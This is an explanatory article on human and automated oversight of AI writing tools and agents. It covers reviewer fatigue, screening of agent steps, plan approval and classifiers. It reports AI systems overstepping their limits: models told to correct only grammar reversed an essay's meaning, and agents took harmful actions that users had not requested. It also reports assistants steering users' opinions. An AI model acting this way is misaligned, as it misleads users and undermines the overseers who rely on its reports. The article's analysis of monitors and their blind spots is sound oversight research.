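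They also warn that constant correction could encourage second-language students to focus on small errors at the expense of the argument. It could raise or lower their anxiety. A nervous writer may be relieved that software will catch a mistake before a teacher does, or may be discouraged by 21 underlines on a short essay, especially if they can't tell which ones are wrong. Neither of Ranalli and Yamashita's experiments measured these feelings.

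In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, suggestions that complete a sentence reduced the average time per writing task by 35% for Indian participants and 30% for Americans.

### Indian writers and American suggestions

Autocomplete proposes words before the writer has chosen any, so the writer has no original version to compare with the suggestion. Agarwal and colleagues studied how autocomplete affected 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Everyone wrote four short texts in English, one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. For 65 participants, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept with one key or ignore by typing on.

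The first food the tool suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants often resisted the suggestions, and none of them wrote about the first public figure it suggested.

Even so, their writing became more like the Americans'. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. A program trained to tell Indian and American texts apart was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For emails requesting leave, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Those emails weren't about food or festivals, so the convergence went beyond the choice of topic.

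Agarwal and colleagues also found that using AI shifted Indian participants' writing towards the Americans' unaided style more than it shifted Americans' writing towards the Indians' unaided style, although both shifts were small. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because the AI did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts.

An Indian participant writing about the festival of Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Nothing in the second description is false, so a writer checking each phrase for mistakes would have no reason to reject it.

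The evidence that suggestions changed people's choice of topic is weaker. Three of the 36 Indian participants with AI chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without it. If the suggestions had no effect, all three people who chose sushi would still be in the AI group about 21% of the time.

Indian participants also did more of the extra work than Americans. They accepted an average of 25% of suggestions per task, compared with 19%, and edited accepted suggestions in slightly more of their tasks (about 64% compared with 59%). Each accepted suggestion also increased their writing speed by less. As with the feminine forms in machine translation, people had to do more to get the same benefit when the default suited them less well.

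### Suggestions that writers barely read

Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw 12,015 autocomplete suggestions and accepted 12.3% of them. Of the rejected suggestions, 69% disappeared within half a second because the writer kept typing. Many writers had probably not read these suggestions, but ignoring autocomplete does no harm because the writer's own words go into the text.

Writers accepted 9.2% of suggestions in the first third of a task and 15.9% in the last third. Approval fatigue could cause such a rise, but the suggestions may also have improved as the tool had more text to work from. The logs can't show how many of the accepted suggestions the writers had read.

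People who trust a tool might read less. The University of Georgia's *Did my computer say it best?* reports that people who received computer advice became more confident in their answers but were 13% less likely to be right than people who received human-based advice. The researcher says that someone who believes in autocorrect may use it without considering whether it helps.

A larger experiment gives some indirect evidence about careless acceptance. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others had an autocomplete assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

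People writing with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. If 2.04 is an odds ratio, as the paper's statistical method suggests, the favourable assistant raised the share of positive sentences from 28% to about 44%.

Most participants wrote at least part of their posts themselves. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and accepted only 11.5% whole. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The larger shift among fast writers is consistent with careless acceptance, but accepting suggestions also saves time, so they may have been fast partly because they accepted more. Careless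 acceptance can't easily explain the shift among people who took several minutes to write five sentences.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few participants noticed the slant. About 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it said that its suggestions were unbalanced. The researchers deliberately made the assistants strongly one-sided, so an ordinary product might have a smaller effect.

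In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how such influence develops. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions with a similar assistant. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished thinking of their own next point, then decided whether they agreed with the suggestion and built on it. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

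The topics of the suggestions that people saw strongly predicted the topics of their finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. A writer can therefore reject the wording of a suggestion and still take up its idea, and a record of accepted and rejected suggestions would not show this influence. Some of the correlation may arise because an assistant that continues a person's text often suggests topics that the person was already about to discuss.

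### Small shifts in the same direction

The influence on any one writer is hard to detect. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, each assistant shifted the average post by half a standard deviation. If opinions follow a normal distribution, a random post written with the favourable assistant would be more positive than a random unaided post about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. As with the translation tool's masculine job titles, the slant would become clear only across many texts.

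*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested nine language models by having them write social media posts based on texts by people. When one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, wrote about feminism, most of its posts were more favourable than the originals. No writer reviewed these posts, so the experiment measures the models' slant before anyone corrects it.

Such a shift isn't always unfair. Nudging everyone towards the same view of social media influences public debate without necessarily disadvantaging a particular group. The Indian writers' case is closer to systemic unfairness, because another group's way of writing replaced theirs. In both cases, writers freely accepted suggestions that seemed reasonable, so asking them to check each suggestion more carefully would not necessarily prevent the shift.

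### From one correction to a new paragraph

Many people now ask a chatbot to improve a whole text at once. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, along with an expert's feedback on each. The instructions ranged from improving the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

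One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for them. A model told to correct only the grammar changed the quoted words to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It removed "perhaps" from the conclusion but otherwise kept it, so the argument no longer made sense.

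The students had revised the same essays after receiving the same feedback. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students did, and they shifted it in a common direction, while the students' changes varied. The expert feedback covered content as well as grammar, which may have encouraged the models to go beyond their instructions. They were also smaller models that companies have since replaced, so newer ones may follow such instructions better.

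In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to say their essays were less creative and not in their own voice. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

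A rewritten paragraph also combines many decisions into one. Suppose it contains 12 changes, and each has a 95% chance of being acceptable to the writer. If the changes are independent, the chance that all 12 are acceptable is 0.95¹², or about 54%. A writer who accepts the whole paragraph will let in at least one unwanted change nearly half the time. Software can mark each change separately, but the writer then has to make 12 decisions again and compare the finished paragraph with the original in case the changes together alter its meaning.

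## How much checking to ask for, and at which steps

Splitting a rewritten paragraph into 12 decisions gives the writer more control but also takes more of their attention. People have limited attention over a working day, so checking a harmless step can leave a reviewer more tired when they reach a harmful one. Fewer checks may therefore prevent more harm, as long as they cover the steps that could cause it.

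### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, expresses this idea as a formula. The chance that a reviewer stops a harmful step at review number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer catches everything for the first C reviews. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each review until it reaches a floor of 0.2. Turan assumed this pattern and did not measure it in real people.

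Suppose an AI agent takes 200 steps, 10 of them harmful and evenly spread, and C is 50. If one person reviews every step, reliability is 1 for the first 50, averages 0.59 over the next 40 and is 0.2 for the last 110. The overall average is

(50 × 1 + 40 × 0.59 + 110 × 0.2) / 200 = 0.478,

so about 5.2 harmful steps pass.

Suppose instead that an automated screen forwards 60 steps to the reviewer, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones, and lets the other 140 take effect. The reviewer's average reliability rises to 0.982, and about 1.2 harmful steps pass, including the one the screen missed. If the screen forwards only 4 harmful steps, about 6.1 pass, which is worse than reviewing everything. Here, selective review lets fewer harmful steps pass than full review only if the screen finds more than about 49% of them, while picking 60 steps at random would find 30%.

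The 49% threshold depends heavily on the reviewer's stamina. To do better than full review, the screen has to find more than 68% of the harmful steps if C is 100, and more than 88% if C is 150. If the reviewer can check all 200 steps without tiring, no screen can do better than full review.

Unlike real people, Turan's reviewer also starts out perfect. If reliability is lower by the same proportion throughout, the 49% stays the same but the benefit shrinks. With a fresh reviewer who catches 17%, like Anthropic's testers early in a session, about 9.2 harmful steps pass under full review and 8.5 with the better screen, so such a reviewer needs clearer information more than fewer steps to check.

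Real fatigue may follow a different curve. In the vigilance experiments, performance began to fall within minutes, while the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested improved during the session. The formula can show when selective review could help, but an organisation would need its own measurements to set a quota.

### Earlier models of limited reviewers

Turan credits the idea of a reviewer who tires to earlier work on "learning to defer", in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FALCON that counts the cases a person has already handled. It may send a hard case to the person early in a session but leave an equally hard one to the AI later.

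The accuracy of FALCON's simulated experts rises as they warm up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. One expert starts at 80%, peaks at 90% and falls towards 60%. The experts recover overnight but not during a session. FALCON outperformed methods that assume constant accuracy, as expected in a simulation where accuracy changes with workload. The result does not show how quickly real experts tire.

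*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) deals with a different limit, the number of cases each person can review. Its method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case, then assigns the whole batch to minimise the cost of errors while keeping each reviewer within a set maximum. Without the maximum, a simpler method might send every case to the best reviewer. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

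Someone has to set those costs. If missed fraud costs far more than blocking an honest customer, the arrangement with the lowest total cost may block many honest customers. Errors against a small group will also add little to the total, unless the organisation gives them extra weight.

### Choosing steps by risk and reversibility

Companies already sort steps by the damage they could do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the rules for Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites. The user must confirm actions with real-world consequences and actively watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email. The agent declines some high-risk tasks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that Article 14 of the AI Act also ties the degree of oversight to risk.

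Watching an agent also has drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. Supervision helped, largely because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But their attention narrowed, so they became less aware of the manipulative designs. The supervision screen also increased their mental load. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing some of the actions.

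Another approach is to check only the actions that nobody can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from those that only read data to those with permanent effects. An action can be undone exactly only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is undoing it has the authority to do so without someone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message doesn't fully undo posting it, because readers may remember it. Restoring a saved file can also cause harm. In the researchers' tests, it erased work that someone else had added after the agent's edit.

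People may disagree about which class an action belongs to. Sufi rated 148 tools with AI assistance and agreed with the project's own draft classes for 75 of them, usually choosing a stricter class for the rest. In Turan's study, a language model judged 125 difficult actions in three roles. As a "pragmatic" reviewer it called 87 of them safe, and as a "cautious" reviewer it called 45 safe. Human reviewers might disagree more or less than these simulated ones.

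The classes did not reduce interruptions either. On records of 1,209 harmless agent sessions, Waghmare and Sufi's rules would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes something. In another set of sessions, their rules covered all 29 harmful actions, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data.

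Sorting steps by risk works better for catching a command that deletes files than for catching a small, repeated unfairness. Writing "he" for a doctor is usually easy to correct and rarely does serious damage by itself. A screen that looks for serious or permanent harm would let such sentences through, even if the tool calls most women doctors "he".

The screen could also forward fewer items when the reviewer is busy. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose this for submarine crew members who watch for cyberattacks alongside other duties. Software would estimate how busy they are from data the vessel already collects, such as the number of nearby ships, and hold back minor alerts at busy times. The researchers have not yet tested whether these data predict how well people review alerts.

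Any screen could use one safeguard from their proposal, which is to record everything it holds back and send some of it to a person anyway. In the 200-step example, a reviewer could check 20 of the 140 held-back steps in each of ten sessions. Across those sessions, the reviewer would see about one harmful step if the screen finds nine in ten, and about nine if it finds only four in ten. Without such a sample, nobody would know whether the screen finds more or less than 49% of harmful steps.

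### Approving a plan instead of each action

An agent can show its whole plan before starting, so the reviewer makes one larger decision instead of many small ones. Developers studied in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) already focused their effort on planning, partly to expose wrong assumptions before the agent wrote any code. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

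*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested plan review with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking trips. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

| What participants could change | Plan quality (out of 5) | Correct results, all tasks | Correct results, one travel task |
|---|---|---|---|
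| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% | 6% |
| The actions | 3.8 | 53% | 23% |
| The plan | 3.6 | 47% | 3% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% | 22% |

The overall differences in correct results could be due to chance. Editing helped with a faulty plan that combined two actions in one step, which led the agent to skip a payment. But when a plan was already perfect, editing lowered its average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. As agents' plans improve, reviewers will find fewer faults to correct, and their edits could make more good plans worse. Involvement in planning also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

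In the travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Only people who could correct the agent's actions had much chance of preventing this. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action.

Checking at a few points during the work is a compromise. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised an agent through multi-step tasks. Confirming its work at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. One likely reason is that a mistake found halfway leaves less work to redo. Mitchell and colleagues suggest placing these checks at the end of a logical unit of work, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together.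 This would help with the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, in which each action looked harmless by itself.

### Flags, and judging before the answer appears

Software can also direct attention by flagging doubtful outputs. Error highlights in translation had mixed results, and the best threshold for a spell checker seemed to depend on both the writer and the text. Flags also become less useful when most are false. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry report in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% to be false alarms. In hospitals, 85% to 99.4% of alarms are invalid.

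A flag based on the AI's own uncertainty can also miss stereotypes. If a translation tool learned from texts in which most surgeons are men, it may be very confident in choosing "he" for a surgeon, so the flag would stay off when the tool repeats the stereotype.

An organisation can reduce anchoring by hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded a view. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and note that it also records what the reviewer thought without help. For example, a recruiter could rank five CVs before seeing the software's ranking, then look again at any CVs ranked differently.

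Asking people to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer suits short decisions better than long pieces of work. A translator would have to translate each sentence before seeing the AI's draft, which would remove most of the time saved. People may also treat the extra step as a formality. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as showing that interruptions help only when they make people think. Mitchell and colleagues add that users may dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI. An organisation could limit these drawbacks by hiding the AI's answer for only a random sample of cases, which would also show how much the answers change reviewers' decisions.

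### Planted errors

Planting known errors among the outputs directly measures the share that checkers catch, as in Anthropic's study. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a checker who misses a test case could take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

Judging one person this way takes many test cases. If a reviewer catches 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 out of 100, it is about 71% to 87%. It is therefore reasonable to give a reviewer a break after a single miss, but not to reprimand them for it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on them.

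Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs with 10 real errors. At the miss rates in Wolfe's luggage experiment, they would miss 3. Adding 100 planted errors would make about one output in ten wrong, and the reviewer would then miss 1.6 of the real errors on average. This requires 100 extra reviews, and the benefit depends on the planted errors resembling real ones.

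Test cases can also check for unfairness. An employer could insert two CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent gender or ethnicity, and send them to different reviewers. Over many pairs, the results would show whether reviewers correct the tool's bias or add their own.

### Breaks, rotation and a second reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide important work among several people, but their paper does not test these measures. Turan's formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra reviewers could help. The table applies it to the same 200 steps, 10 of them harmful, and assumes that two reviewers miss harmful steps independently of each other.

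| Arrangement | Total reviews | Harmful steps that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One person reviews everything | 200 | 5.2 |
| Two people review half each | 200 | 2.4 |
| Two people review everything in the same order | 400 | 4.0 |
| Two people review everything in opposite orders | 400 | 2.0 |

When two people check everything in the same order, they get tired at the same steps. Splitting the work between them stops more harm with half as many reviews. Having both check everything, but in opposite orders, stops slightly more harm than splitting, because one reviewer is fresh when the other is tired. This is possible only when the outputs can wait, as with a stack of loan applications.

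The least reliable part of this calculation is the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. A second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may trust it, and two people who see the same AI suggestion may make the same mistake. Second reviews therefore work best when each person decides without seeing the other's answer. Rotation also gives people practice at doing the task without AI, a benefit the formula leaves out.

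### Audits of pooled decisions

None of these arrangements lets one person see a slight tendency spread across thousands of outputs. Detecting it requires an audit of pooled decisions, which is part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. An auditor can compare how often the tool recommends women and men, how often reviewers overrule it for each group, and what the final decisions are for each.

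An audit also needs large samples. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women. An auditor needs about 360 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the disadvantaged group makes up only 2% of applicants, the auditor needs roughly 9,000 applications in total. A small employer may never collect that many, but the tool's vendor could pool data from all its customers.

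Audits also come after the tool has affected the people in the data. They require information about gender or ethnicity that an employer may have hidden from its recruiters for good reasons. And the auditor still has to decide which differences are unfair. But an audit can lead to a change in the tool, which helps everyone who uses it afterwards.

### Automated checks in place of approvals

A program can check every step without getting tired. Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands far more often than the human testers did, and it did not get worse in long sessions. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This second comparison is weaker, because users were not randomly assigned to the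 two modes and a model graded the harm.

Automated checkers need good information as much as people do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", a routine programming command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on instructions stored in a separate file. An approver who reads only the command cannot tell which it will delete.

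Wu and colleagues' system, CAPER, runs each command in an isolated environment and records its effects. A language model then compares those effects with the user's request and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. The researchers tested CAPER on 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, and on 102 harmless versions of the same tasks. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the harmful tasks with CAPER and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. CAPER blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. It cannot undo effects outside the isolated environment, such as a sent email, so the researchers cut off outside network access.

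An automated checker can miss the same errors that the model it checks makes. If the translation tool and its checker both learned from texts in which doctors are usually men, the tool may write "he" for a doctor and the checker may accept it. Using a checker from another company reduces this risk but does not remove it, because companies train their models on similar material.

The checker also repeats its mistakes. If 1,000 users meet the same kind of harmful command and the checker does not recognise it, the command may get through for all of them. If each user had an independent 10% chance of noticing it, about 100 would, and any of them could report it. Poor individual reviewers can therefore still help discover new problems as a group, provided someone collects their reports.

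But people and programs can miss the same things. Anthropic's testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Using both instead of the classifier alone would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human approval after an automated check may therefore add very little unless the person has different information. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the production systems that customers depend on.

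### Reasons to keep people involved

Even if a program catches more errors than a person does, it cannot be held accountable for errors. *When Agents Act Unwatched* distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organisation accountable for it. Naming a responsible person can support both, but only if that person has the power and time to prevent harm.

Someone turned down for a loan also needs a way to contest the decision. A human reviewer can consider new facts, explain the reasons and change the result. A lender could offer this review to anyone who asks, without having a person approve every application in advance. But appeals cannot replace audits, because people who do not know that software made a mistake are unlikely to appeal.

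People may also find a decision about their child or their freedom more legitimate if another person has considered it, even when software would be equally accurate. This is a reason for the reviewer to actually consider the case, because a signature from someone who read nothing would mislead the people affected about how the authority reached its decision.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Shall Not Pass!* that companies should keep some entry-level programming as practice for junior developers, even when AI could do it, so that these developers gain the skill to judge the code they later approve. This supports doing some tasks by hand rather than approving more of the AI's output.

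Choudhuri and colleagues also surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft about where they did and did not want AI in their work. They sorted 1,535 answers by the most autonomy each allowed the AI. Of these, 74% required the developer to do the work or approve the AI's work before it took effect. Another 10% let the AI proceed unless the developer vetoed it, and 16% allowed full automation.

| Type of work | Typical limit | Odds of accepting more autonomy, compared with development |
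|---|---|---|
| Testing, code review and security | AI does the work, developer signs off | 1.67 |
| Development | AI does the work, developer signs off | 1 |
| Infrastructure and operations | AI does the work, developer signs off | 0.79 (may be chance) |
| Design and planning | AI only suggests | 0.42 |
| Mentoring, communication, learning and documentation | AI only suggests | 0.33 |

These preferences come from developers at one company that has embraced AI, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The survey does not show where human checks catch the most errors. Stated preferences can also differ from behavior, since many Claude Code users have turned off the approvals that most of the surveyed developers wanted to keep.

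Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, and one explained that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Those who identified strongly with a task were less willing to give up the final decision. But developers with more demanding tasks were more willing to let AI proceed without their sign-off.

Given this last finding, if managers let overloaded staff choose which checks to drop, checks may disappear where people are busiest, regardless of the risk to others. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend separating repetitive work, which a company can automate with little loss of skill, from difficult work that builds judgement. A manager who counts only approvals cannot tell which kind of work they cover.
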